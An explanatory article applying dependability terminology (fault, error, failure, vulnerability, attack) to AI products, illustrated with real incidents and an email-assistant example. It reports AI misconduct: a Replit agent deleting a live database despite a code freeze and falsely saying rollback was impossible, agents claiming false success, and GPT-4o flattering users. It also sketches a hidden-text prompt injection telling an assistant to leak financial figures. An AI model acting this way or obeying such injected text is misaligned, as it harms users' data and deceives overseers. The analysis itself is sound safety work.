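# Errors, glitches, vulnerabilities and attacks in AI systems, and why the attack surface of AI is hard to bound

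## How engineers describe what goes wrong in a system

When a product built on artificial intelligence (AI) does harm, the cause may be an ordinary mistake by its model, a technical glitch, a failure that nobody noticed, an exploitable weakness, or a deliberate attack. The assessor who has to determine the cause may be a security team, an auditor, a regulator, an insurer or a registry that catalogues software weaknesses. Their decision affects who has to repair the product and whether the public or the police hear about the problem. Assessors also have to estimate where the next problem could come from. For attacks, this means mapping the product's attack surface, which is all the points and channels through which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or influence what it does. Adding AI to a product makes its attack surface much harder to map.

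Most of the terms engineers use to describe what goes wrong in a system are older than today's AI. Engineers developed them for telephone networks, aircraft and transaction systems. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to create a single set of terms for engineers concerned with accidents and those concerned with intruders.

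### The parts of an AI product

A language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces new text in response to the text it receives, called the prompt. People type some prompts, but *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out that prompts are now also built into document-retrieval software, agents and customer-facing products, so much of what a model reads comes from other software. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, that the model can call by producing the right text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that assembles the prompt, calls the tools, keeps track of progress and schedules checks.

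The model is therefore one component. The system is the model together with the software, data and tools around it, and the product is what a company sells or deploys to users. The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems in a similar way. Recital 97, reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*, treats a model as an essential component that becomes an AI system only with further parts, such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the Act does not define "AI agent", but an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system. The distinction matters because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, the Act and similar frameworks give model providers and system providers different duties, although the terms remain unsettled.

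An email assistant might read a user's mail and attachments, search the web, and send messages in the user's name. The model writes the text and chooses the tools. The system adds the mailbox connection, the attachment reader, the contacts list, the search and sending tools, and the permissions that govern them. The product is the subscription an office buys, including the settings page. Any of these parts can have a fault. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah et al. (2026) collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 real agent systems and found them in the reasoning components, the code that coordinates steps, the connections to tools, and the environments where the agents run.

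### From fault to failure

The 2004 paper arranges trouble in a chain. A *fault* is the cause. It produces an *erroneous state*, meaning that some part of what the system currently stores or computes is wrong in a way that could lead to trouble. If the wrong state reaches the outside and the service departs from correct service, that event is a *failure*. (The paper's own word for the middle link is "error", which in talk about AI usually means a wrong answer. "Erroneous state" keeps the two apart.)

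Suppose the assistant's calendar code reads every date with the month first. The fault can lie dormant for a year. Then a British supplier writes "04/03", meaning 4 March, and the fault becomes active, so the assistant records 3 April in its notes. If the user only wanted to know who had written, the wrong date has no effect. Many erroneous states end this way, unused or overwritten. But if the assistant replies to confirm a delivery on 3 April, the service has failed. The failure of one system is a fault for the next, so the supplier's scheduling program, which takes the reply as its input, now has a fault that came from outside.

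Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an erroneous state, so naming the fault is a judgement. An engineer can always ask what caused the fault, such as why the developer assumed American dates or why no reviewer objected, and has to decide where to stop. In *Dependability and its Threats*, conference slides on the same taxonomy, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell call the fault a "facility for stopping recursion" and mark it as dependent on context.

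Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how long the chain from fault to failure can get in an agent. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of looking Alex up. The erroneous state was the record that Alex had been asked, and the failure was the unfinished task.

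Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to 95 failed runs and placed the typical fault about 18% of the way through, long before any visible symptom. In 37 of the 88 runs that already had human labels, they placed the fault earlier than the step the human labellers had marked as decisive. This mismatch shows that careful readers of the same log can stop tracing causes back at different steps. It does not prove either side wrong, because an AI model did Wang and colleagues' annotation and the human labellers had answered a slightly different question (which step, if corrected, would have saved the run).

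### Sorting faults

The 2004 paper classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values.

| Viewpoint | Values | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | development / operational | Did it arise while people were building the system, or during use? |
| System boundaries | internal / external | Did it start inside the system or outside it? |
| Cause | natural / human-made | Did a person have a part in it? |
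| Dimension | hardware / software | Does it affect the machine, or programs and data? |
| Objective | malicious / non-malicious | Did somebody want to do harm? |
| Intent | deliberate / non-deliberate | Did somebody mean to take the action? |
| Capability | accidental / incompetence | Was the person competent to do the job? |
| Persistence | permanent / transient | Does it stay or pass? |

Eight two-way choices give 256 combinations, of which the paper finds 31 likely. Natural faults, for instance, have no objective or intent.

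The paper distinguishes a fault's intent (whether it was deliberate) from its objective (whether it was malicious). A developer who drops the "send this message?" confirmation because users find it annoying has acted deliberately but without malice. The paper calls this kind of fault a bad decision rather than a mistake, and notes that people often recognise it as a fault only after the system has misbehaved. A board of inquiry or a court may have to settle whether the decision was also incompetent.

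Where the system boundary is drawn also affects the count of causes. Leaving malicious faults aside, the slides attribute roughly 60% of failures in computer systems such as back-end servers to development faults. In larger systems with people at the controls, such as airliners and telephone networks, development faults account for only 15–20%, and human interaction is the largest cause at 40–50%. According to a footnote, these interaction faults often trace back to development faults, as when an operator presses the wrong button because it was badly placed.

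### Vulnerabilities, attacks and what they damage

An external fault usually harms a system only if the system also has an internal fault. The 2004 paper defines a *vulnerability* as "an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system" and an *attack* as a malicious external fault. Its standard example is a program that fails to check the length of its input. The missing check is an internal, non-malicious development fault, and the script that exploits it is an external, malicious, operational fault. Attacks can also target hardware. Someone who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer until it produces errors, and so gets past a security check, has also committed a malicious external fault.

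A vulnerability in this sense does not require an attacker. In the paper's analogy, a physical disturbance "exploits" a lack of shielding. According to the paper, developers may also leave a system unprotected on purpose, to save money or make it easier to use. Security registries use narrower, competing definitions.

In the paper, security has three parts. *Confidentiality* is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. *Integrity* is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and in security "improper" means "unauthorised". *Availability* is readiness to provide correct service for authorised actions. The email assistant loses confidentiality if it forwards a salary list to a stranger, integrity if a stranger's message rewrites its stored notes, and availability if a malformed attachment makes it hang all morning. An organisation's *security policy* is the set of constraints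 it wants a system to follow to prevent failures like these.

### Hazard, incident and risk

Safety engineers start from harm and work backwards. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) defines a *hazard* as a set of conditions that can result in a system harming health, life, assets or the environment. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction between incidents as actual harms and hazards as potential ones. *Risk* combines how likely a hazard is to turn into harm with how severe the harm would be. For example, Khlaaf considers a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups, and rates the severity as "critical", because many people could suffer, and the likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand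 and one in ten.

Khlaaf also argues that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. If a user dictates a cruel message and an assistant sends it word for word, the assistant has not failed in the engineers' sense, but it may still be part of an incident.

Sources differ in how they use the word "error". Khlaaf follows an international standard in which an error can be a human action that leads to a wrong result, and a fault is how that error appears in the software. This reverses the order in the 2004 paper, where the fault comes before the error. Khlaaf acknowledges that standards don't use these terms consistently.

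### The missing specification

The whole chain depends on what counts as "correct service". If engineers can't say what correct service would have been, they can't say that a failure occurred, and they have no fault to look for. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies the 2004 definitions directly to AI and counts "semantically incorrect text" as a failure. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which text is incorrect.

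In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) compare a program that computes tax returns with one that writes captions for photographs. A single wrong tax return for valid inputs is a bug, whereas a caption is only better or worse than another, and judges disagree about which is better. Developers turned to machine learning for captions because nobody could write down a rule for producing them.

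Blame then becomes hard to assign. The captioning program had three learned parts. A detector listed the objects in a photograph, a sentence writer turned the list into candidate sentences, and a ranker picked one. For one photograph with no blender in it, the program produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the sentence writer had treated a sitting blender as plausible, and the ranker had still picked the sentence. In another case, researchers corrected the detector's list by hand and the caption got worse, mentioning a person who was not in the picture. Kästner and colleagues argue that in the tax program, repairing one part should never make the whole less correct.

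Agents have the same problem on a larger scale. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The action is wrong, but no component appears to have failed on its own. *SETA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing faults through systems with several AI components, points out that blaming the first component that visibly fails can also mislead. Written rules are necessarily incomplete, so an earlier component may have passed on a subtly wrong state without breaking any of them. Wang and colleagues add a difficulty specific to stored text, which is that a note in an agent's memory can be false even when a conventional integrity check confirms that it is exactly as the agent saved it.

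Developers may not be able to write a complete specification for the email assistant. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) lists email drafting among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify. A complete formal specification would be a program that checks other programs for correctness, and the paper conjectures that for many tasks no such program could be shorter than a million lines. For some tasks, people also disagree about what a good result is. Even modest instructions can omit requirements. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes a coding agent that was given a memory budget of 8 GB by an author who assumed that any reasonable design would leave some of it free. The fix was to state that requirement in the instructions.

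"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) already defines failure by what the system is for. It allows that a service can match its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification contains the fault. It also describes failures as potentially "subjective and disputable". Kästner and colleagues concede that most ordinary software has only informal specifications, or none on paper. People could in principle write a specification for a tax program when a dispute arises, but they often cannot for a learned component. Disputes about what counts as a failure, which the 2004 paper treats as a complication, therefore become routine.

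Developers of language models do write partial specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's public document on intended behaviour as, among other things, a way for people to tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". It also says that the document describes the model and not the whole product, and that training can never cover every situation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, using everyday text requests with no tricks in them. Compliance with the document ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

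Harder cases expose gaps in a model's specification itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. For example, one user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Three AI judges, each given the full text of OpenAI's specification, ruled on whether answers complied. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The requests were difficult by design, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest that looking up the rule may not settle a disputed case.

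Some requirements are much easier to specify than others. *CAPE* (2025) argues that developers can turn many requirements for language models into executable rules, check outputs against them and train on the results. Developers probably won't be able to do this with "Write a tactful reply" for a long time, but software can check every message against "Never send an attachment outside the company without the user's approval." Security policies consist of rules like the second, and the 2004 paper describes a security policy as a partial specification of the system. The chain therefore describes breaches of policy better than it describes poor quality, provided that someone wrote the policy down beforehand. For other requirements, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists defining a system's purpose as a research problem.

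### One wrong message

A finance manager asks the email assistant to send the quarter's unpublished figures to the firm's accountant, Anna Keller. The assistant sends them to an address at Northgate, an outside company. Any of the following could have caused this.

- The contacts list holds two people called Anna Keller, and the model chose the one who works at Northgate.
- The night before, an update to the contacts tool shifted the address column by one row, so that the accountant's name came back with a Northgate address beside it.
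- The accountant had left Northgate and sent her new address in a scanned attachment. The attachment reader skipped the page without a warning, and the assistant used the old address.
- A routine notice from Northgate, written for human readers, asked customers to send quarterly figures to its office. The assistant treated the notice as an instruction.
- Somebody at Northgate hid a line of white text in an attachment, telling any AI assistant that read it to send financial figures to that address.

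In the manager's "sent" folder, the message looks the same in all five cases.

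## Ordinary errors and glitches

If the email assistant sent the figures to the wrong Anna Keller because two contacts share that name, it made an ordinary error. The model was running as its developers had trained it, but it chose the wrong contact. If an overnight update had shifted the address column by one row, the cause was a glitch, and an engineer could find the update, undo it and get correct addresses again. The finance manager can't tell from the message which of these happened, and most people would call both of them bugs. But the repairs are very different, because an engineer can't stop a model from confusing namesakes by deleting a line of code.

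### Why a trained model has an error rate

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which software adjusts the network until it is good at predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. The model generalises from this text, and some of its generalisations are wrong, so it has an error rate, as a spam filter does. Developers can measure this rate on a sample of questions, but the rate doesn't show which later answers will be wrong.

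Language models give unusually convincing wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call confident falsehoods like these hallucinations.

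Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain them by comparing writing with marking. Take everything plausible that a model might write and divide it into valid statements and errors. Then use the model as a marker. Give it a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model assigns it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Even if the training text contains no mistakes, the paper proves that

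error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The middle term is also tiny for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know". If the model marks birthdays no better than a coin toss, its marking error is one half, and nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

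Spelling follows patterns, so models are good at recognizing correct spelling and rarely misspell words. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from an estimator developed by Alan Turing. When a sample contains many things seen only once, there are probably many more that it missed.

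Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task. Several models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts correctly.

A finished product could still avoid making false statements. A program that used a database of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how the field scores its models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score.

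In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite a factual quiz on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters of the quiz wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors. As a simple remedy, they tried asking four leading models each question twice and withholding the answer if the two replies disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

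This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is the main reason current models hallucinate, and other researchers emphasise different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both the scoring argument and a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The two are compatible if a model may decline to answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites studies in which models failed to retrieve or apply knowledge under a particular prompt, so missing knowledge was only part of the problem. Later training can also add falsehoods. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), experiments on six models showed that training recipes designed for reasoning made models memorise false facts they had generated.

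Error rates have been falling. As of December 2026, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, was Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. In the spring, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, on an easier set of questions.

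Such figures are comparable only if they have the same denominator. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came close with 8%, presumably by declining to answer most of what it didn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 would score above 50%, despite being the most accurate model.

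Error rates also depend on the task. On the twelve hardest settings of *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a known reference world, several strong models from OpenAI and Anthropic hallucinated 15% to 20% of the time. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages that five recent models mentioned did not exist, which is a security problem because attackers can register the names. The wording of a question can also change the result. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) varied the prompts and found inconsistency above 50% on some benchmarks, including a medical one. A vendor's error rate from a quiz is therefore a poor guide to how often an email assistant will pick the wrong contact.

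### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

On 5 August, a routing bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so users sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, while others noticed nothing.

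On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The configuration occasionally made the models assign a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The problem affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

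The compiler bug was the hardest to find. To choose the next token, the software ranks the candidates by probability, and it splits this ranking across many chips because the model itself is split across them. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) had converted some steps to 32-bit. Parts of the calculation could therefore rank different tokens as most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list. Anthropic's engineers had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround.

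That exposed a different fault, which the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates could pick entirely the wrong ones, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. The symptoms also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there, then rolled it back on Opus 3 after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It also rolled back the change on Sonnet 4, though it never reproduced the bug there. It published no percentages for the corruption and compiler bugs.

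Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments before a release, and none of these caught the problems. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the bugs barely lowered its test scores, and the evaluations were already noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody connected a jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine load-balancing change. Detection was harder still because people expect some bad answers from a language model, so a few more look like normal variation.

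### A test for telling them apart

A problem is a glitch if correcting one identifiable defect restores the earlier behaviour. It is an ordinary error if its rate falls only with more training, different data or a changed design. Anthropic's routing bug is a clear glitch, because once engineers corrected the routing, short requests went back to the right servers and the same model answered them as before. The invented birthdays are ordinary errors, because the model had no earlier, better behaviour to restore.

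Glitch tokens are harder to classify, despite their name. These are entries in a model's vocabulary that make it respond as if it had received some other text, and researchers have been cataloguing them since 2023. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 of them. They still occur in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fort awesome", which a model correctly describes as a library of icons. Without the space, the string becomes a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts.

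Tang and colleagues asked ten openly available models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of the entries. However, 15% to 29% of these failures were in counting alone, which is the "DEEPSEEK" problem again and arguably just ordinary error.

A local repair often works for the rest. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that stand for the same text, without changing the model. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and broke no normal ones. A cruder repair, deleting the rule that builds the token "rastructure", also stopped one model from handling "Infrastructure" properly. In that model, 5% of the glitch tokens had no alternative sequence.

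A token that this method fixes meets the test reasonably well, if "earlier behaviour" can mean the model's behaviour on the same text divided differently. But Tang and colleagues attribute differences between models in the number of such tokens mainly to vocabulary size, the coverage of the training text and how developers trained the tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), and nobody can patch these factors one at a time.

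### When an update changes several things

The test is harder to apply when a product worsens after several changes at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several candidate improvements, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Formal evaluations and a small user trial had good results, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. It began rolling the update back within days.

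This was ordinary error at a higher rate, not a glitch. The model was running exactly as OpenAI had trained it. The rollback restored the more balanced model, but a rollback replaces everything that changed, so it shows only that the cause was somewhere in the update. OpenAI identified no single change whose removal would have fixed the model, and it called its account of the causes an early assessment. The lasting remedy was different training and better tests.

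Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through something that looked similar to its users in March and April 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, audited 6,852 session files and found the agent shifting from researching first to editing first. This time the company could separate the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

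- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits were making the program look frozen. Users preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. The code cleared it on every later turn instead, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
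- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They reverted the change on 20 April.

An assessor has to apply the test to each change in "the update", because no single label fits them all. The clearing of old reasoning was a glitch. Reversing the lower default restored the earlier behaviour, but the default was not a glitch, because the software did what Anthropic intended. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a bad decision. The word limit could be classed as a glitch or not. It was one removable cause, but nothing malfunctioned, and Anthropic says it caused damage in combination with other changes to the instructions.

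Developers can also find the defect and still be unable to remove it from the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward that tended to score answers higher when they mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to ordinary conversations, probably in part because OpenAI reused the models' own outputs as training data.

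OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Removing the reward therefore did nothing for that model, and engineers had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins. The training process had a specific, correctable defect, but GPT-5.5 was running as trained, so its goblins were ordinary errors. An assessor should therefore say whether a label describes the training process or the model.

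### Permissions decide how bad an error is

Classifying a problem as an error or a glitch does not indicate how much harm it does. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it was to change nothing.

Lemkin posted about the incident as it happened. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered it manually. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry with AI-generated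 text, nevertheless records "permanent data loss".

When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reports, and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. This explanation is poor evidence about the cause, because the same agent had just made a confident but false statement about the backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode that limits the agent to planning and discussion. NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

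Neither man's public statements identify a defect in the model that made it disregard the freeze, so the deletion looks like an ordinary error. Masad's main remedy, separating the development database from the live one, limited what such errors could affect and didn't depend on making them rarer. The freeze was an instruction, and models don't follow every instruction, but an agent without access to the live database can't delete it. The same command would have done little harm in a development copy. In terms of Khlaaf's two components of risk, separating the databases lowers the severity of the error even if its likelihood stays the same. The missing separation was itself a fault in the product's design.

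Limiting permissions doesn't prevent every harm. The false statement about the rollback required no access, but if Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. The email assistant can also cause harm either through its permissions or because a person doesn't catch its mistake. If it chooses the wrong Anna Keller when it can only draft messages, the finance manager may or may not notice the Northgate address, but if it can also send them, the figures go to the wrong person without that check.

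## Silent failures

Lemkin found out that Replit's agent was wrong about his backups when he tried the rollback anyway. The email assistant can fail with even less warning. If its attachment reader skips the page with the accountant's new address, the finance manager sees an ordinary sent message and has no reason to look for a fault.

Avižienis and colleagues classify failures partly by detectability, separately from their causes. A failure is *signalled* if a mechanism in the system checks the service, finds it wrong and warns the user, and *unsignalled* otherwise. The checking mechanism can also fail, by missing a real failure or raising a false alarm. Their 2004 paper uses "silent failure" only for a system that delivers nothing at all. In work on AI, the term usually means an unsignalled failure, and the system often still produces output.

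Whether a failure is silent is therefore a separate question from what caused it. An error, a glitch or an attack can each be silent or noticeable.

| Cause | Signalled | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The assistant writes to the wrong Anna Keller, and the mail server warns that the address is outside the firm. | The assistant writes to the wrong Anna Keller and reports the task as done. |
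| Glitch | After the update, the contacts tool reports that its address column is damaged. | The contacts tool returns wrong addresses in the right format. |
| Attack | A scanner finds the hidden instruction an hour later and alerts the security team. | The assistant follows the hidden instruction, and no alert appears. |

Attackers usually prefer the right-hand column, and some plant backdoors designed to escape testing, but accidents can be just as quiet.

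Whether a failure is silent also depends on the observer. The 2004 paper calls a failure *inconsistent* when users perceive it differently, and some may even get correct service. Anthropic's routing bug was of this kind. A failure may also be clear in a log but silent to a user who never opens it.

### Fluent answers

Engineers sometimes design a system so that, as far as possible, it fails only by stopping. This is inconvenient, but the user knows that the system has failed. A language model nearly always produces an answer, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The model computes a probability for each token, but this measures how likely the text is, not whether a statement is true. Most users never see these probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by its wording.

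AI models that judge other models' work have the same weakness. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Advani calls this "false success" and tested whether five AI judges could recognise it.

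The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the prompts, even with the full task specification. Confident closing phrases raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 points, whether or not the agent had done the work.

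A much simpler classifier, based on word and word-pair frequencies, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Hiding the 30 most important trigger words hardly changed its performance. This suggests it had not just relearned the rule Advani used to label false successes, which relied partly on their closing phrases. The result is encouraging for companies that can collect labelled failures from their own product. It is weaker evidence about the best current judges, because the five Advani tested included older models such as GPT-4o.

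### Drift and the Epic sepsis model

A model learns from data collected at particular places and times. *Drift* is a later change in the incoming data, or in how the data relate to the outcome. The software still accepts the new data and returns a score in the usual format, so accuracy can fall without any error message. Moving a model to a new site can have the same effect. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists differences in patients, medical practice and data quality between hospitals as reasons models that do well in research can disappoint in use.

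Sepsis is a severe, sometimes fatal reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system.

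The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold in the study, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. These patients had low scores, as healthy patients would. The model also produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, so it would have appeared to staff to be working, but only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Its definition of sepsis explains more of the gap than drift does. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians were already recognising. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful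 one. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it reduces false positives. This is true, but a higher threshold can't find any of the patients the model missed, and would probably make it miss more.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites later external tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at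 every site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Hospitals also need to check the new model locally. One health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. A hospital that borrowed the higher threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, and nothing on the screen would look unusual. Even at the right local threshold, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters were false alarms. Staff who learn to ignore such alerts can miss sepsis cases that the model correctly flagged.

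Deploying a model can itself cause drift. Alerts may lead clinicians to order more tests and antibiotics, which changes both the data the model receives and the records researchers use to evaluate it. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some evidence that such changes didn't distort their results much.

### Processors that compute wrongly

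A faulty chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a computation that gave the size of a non-empty file as zero. The decompression program therefore skipped the file, and a database ended up with files missing. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. Engineers had reduced random bit flips, an older kind of hardware fault with causes such as cosmic rays, to about one per million.

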